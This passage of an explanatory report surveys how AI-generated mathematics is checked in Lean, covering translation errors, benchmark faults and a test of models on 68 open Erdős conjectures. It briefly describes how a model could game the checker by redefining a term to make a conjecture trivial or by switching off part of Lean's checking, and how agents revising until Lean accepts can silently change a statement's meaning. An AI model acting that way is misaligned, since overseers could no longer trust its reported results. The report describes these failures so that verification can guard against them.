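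Translation into Lean can also hide an error in a candidate's reasoning, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. Suppose a candidate's proof that *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8 for odd *n* relies on the false claim that any number divisible by both 4 and 2 is divisible by 8. If the translator replaces that claim with the valid step that *k*(*k* + 1) is even, where *n* = 2*k* + 1, Lean accepts the result and the flawed proof passes.

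### How accurate is translation into Lean?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two language-model judges each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search and feedback from Lean, produced well-formed translations for 87.2% of the statements, but translations for only 57.7% passed. Three people reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that failed and confirmed that 54 had the wrong meaning. After allowing for the few errors among those that passed, about 30% of the agent's well-formed translations were wrong.

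Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the meaning test. An agent that revises until Lean stops reporting errors can make a statement valid by changing its meaning.

Newer models translate much better. As the judge, GPT-5.2 passed 83% of the single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review of the 54 well-formed translations that GPT-5.2 rejected found only four real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly checking its own work, though the same procedure had matched human reviewers on earlier translations. The review didn't cover the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and a few of those may be wrong. Research problems are probably harder to translate than textbook statements, which use standard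 definitions.

Published benchmarks contain such errors too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from an audit of five Lean benchmarks. Of these, 398 were confirmed mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem. The paper shows that such defects can raise or lower a system's reported score.

Imperfect translation can still give a useful reward. Gupta and Joshi describe training that rewarded a model's most common answer only if the translation system mentioned earlier, which has 84.5% precision, could prove it in Lean. In one example, the trained model averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56% from training with the true answers.

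### A test on 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures. Bloom, who runs the main website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A public library already had Lean statements for 50. The researchers produced the other 18 with an automatic translator, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

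A model could prove or disprove a conjecture. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program, Comparator, then rebuilt the submission in isolation. It accepted a proof only if the theorem and all its definitions were identical to the trusted copy and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Without these precautions, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or switch off part of Lean's checking.

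GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none. GPT-6 Astra reached a total of five after further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
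| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. GPT-6 Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the 63 conjectures that remain open, without success.

Coverage, not precision, limited the search here. Experts had no false proofs to sort through, and spending more produced more solutions. In the informal attempt on 700 Erdős problems, by contrast, a judge with a false accept rate of 10% would have left about five wrong answers for every correct one. The failures don't show how often the model had a correct argument it couldn't formalise, so the test may understate its mathematical ability.

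Formal checking also can't settle what an ambiguous question means. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set. The system disproved the claim for one definition of density and proved it for another, and a third version remains open.

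Lean can also check far larger proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Claude.

### Why most knowledge questions have no formal route

A proof checker can only establish what follows from its assumptions, and the answer to most knowledge questions depends on whether the assumptions are true. In the telephone-lease example, Lean could confirm that nine months at $10,500 a year comes to $7,875. But someone would first have to enter the exemption for low-value leases as an assumption, and the judge may not know whether that exemption exists and covers this lease. Many legal and medical questions also depend on terms such as "reasonable care" that have no agreed formal definition.

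A trusted source that states the fact directly is the closest substitute for a checker on these questions. A judge that finds the right passage of IFRS 16 doesn't have to recall the rule, but it can still misread the passage or use one that is out of date. Its false accept rate may fall a lot, but it won't get close to zero the way Lean's does.
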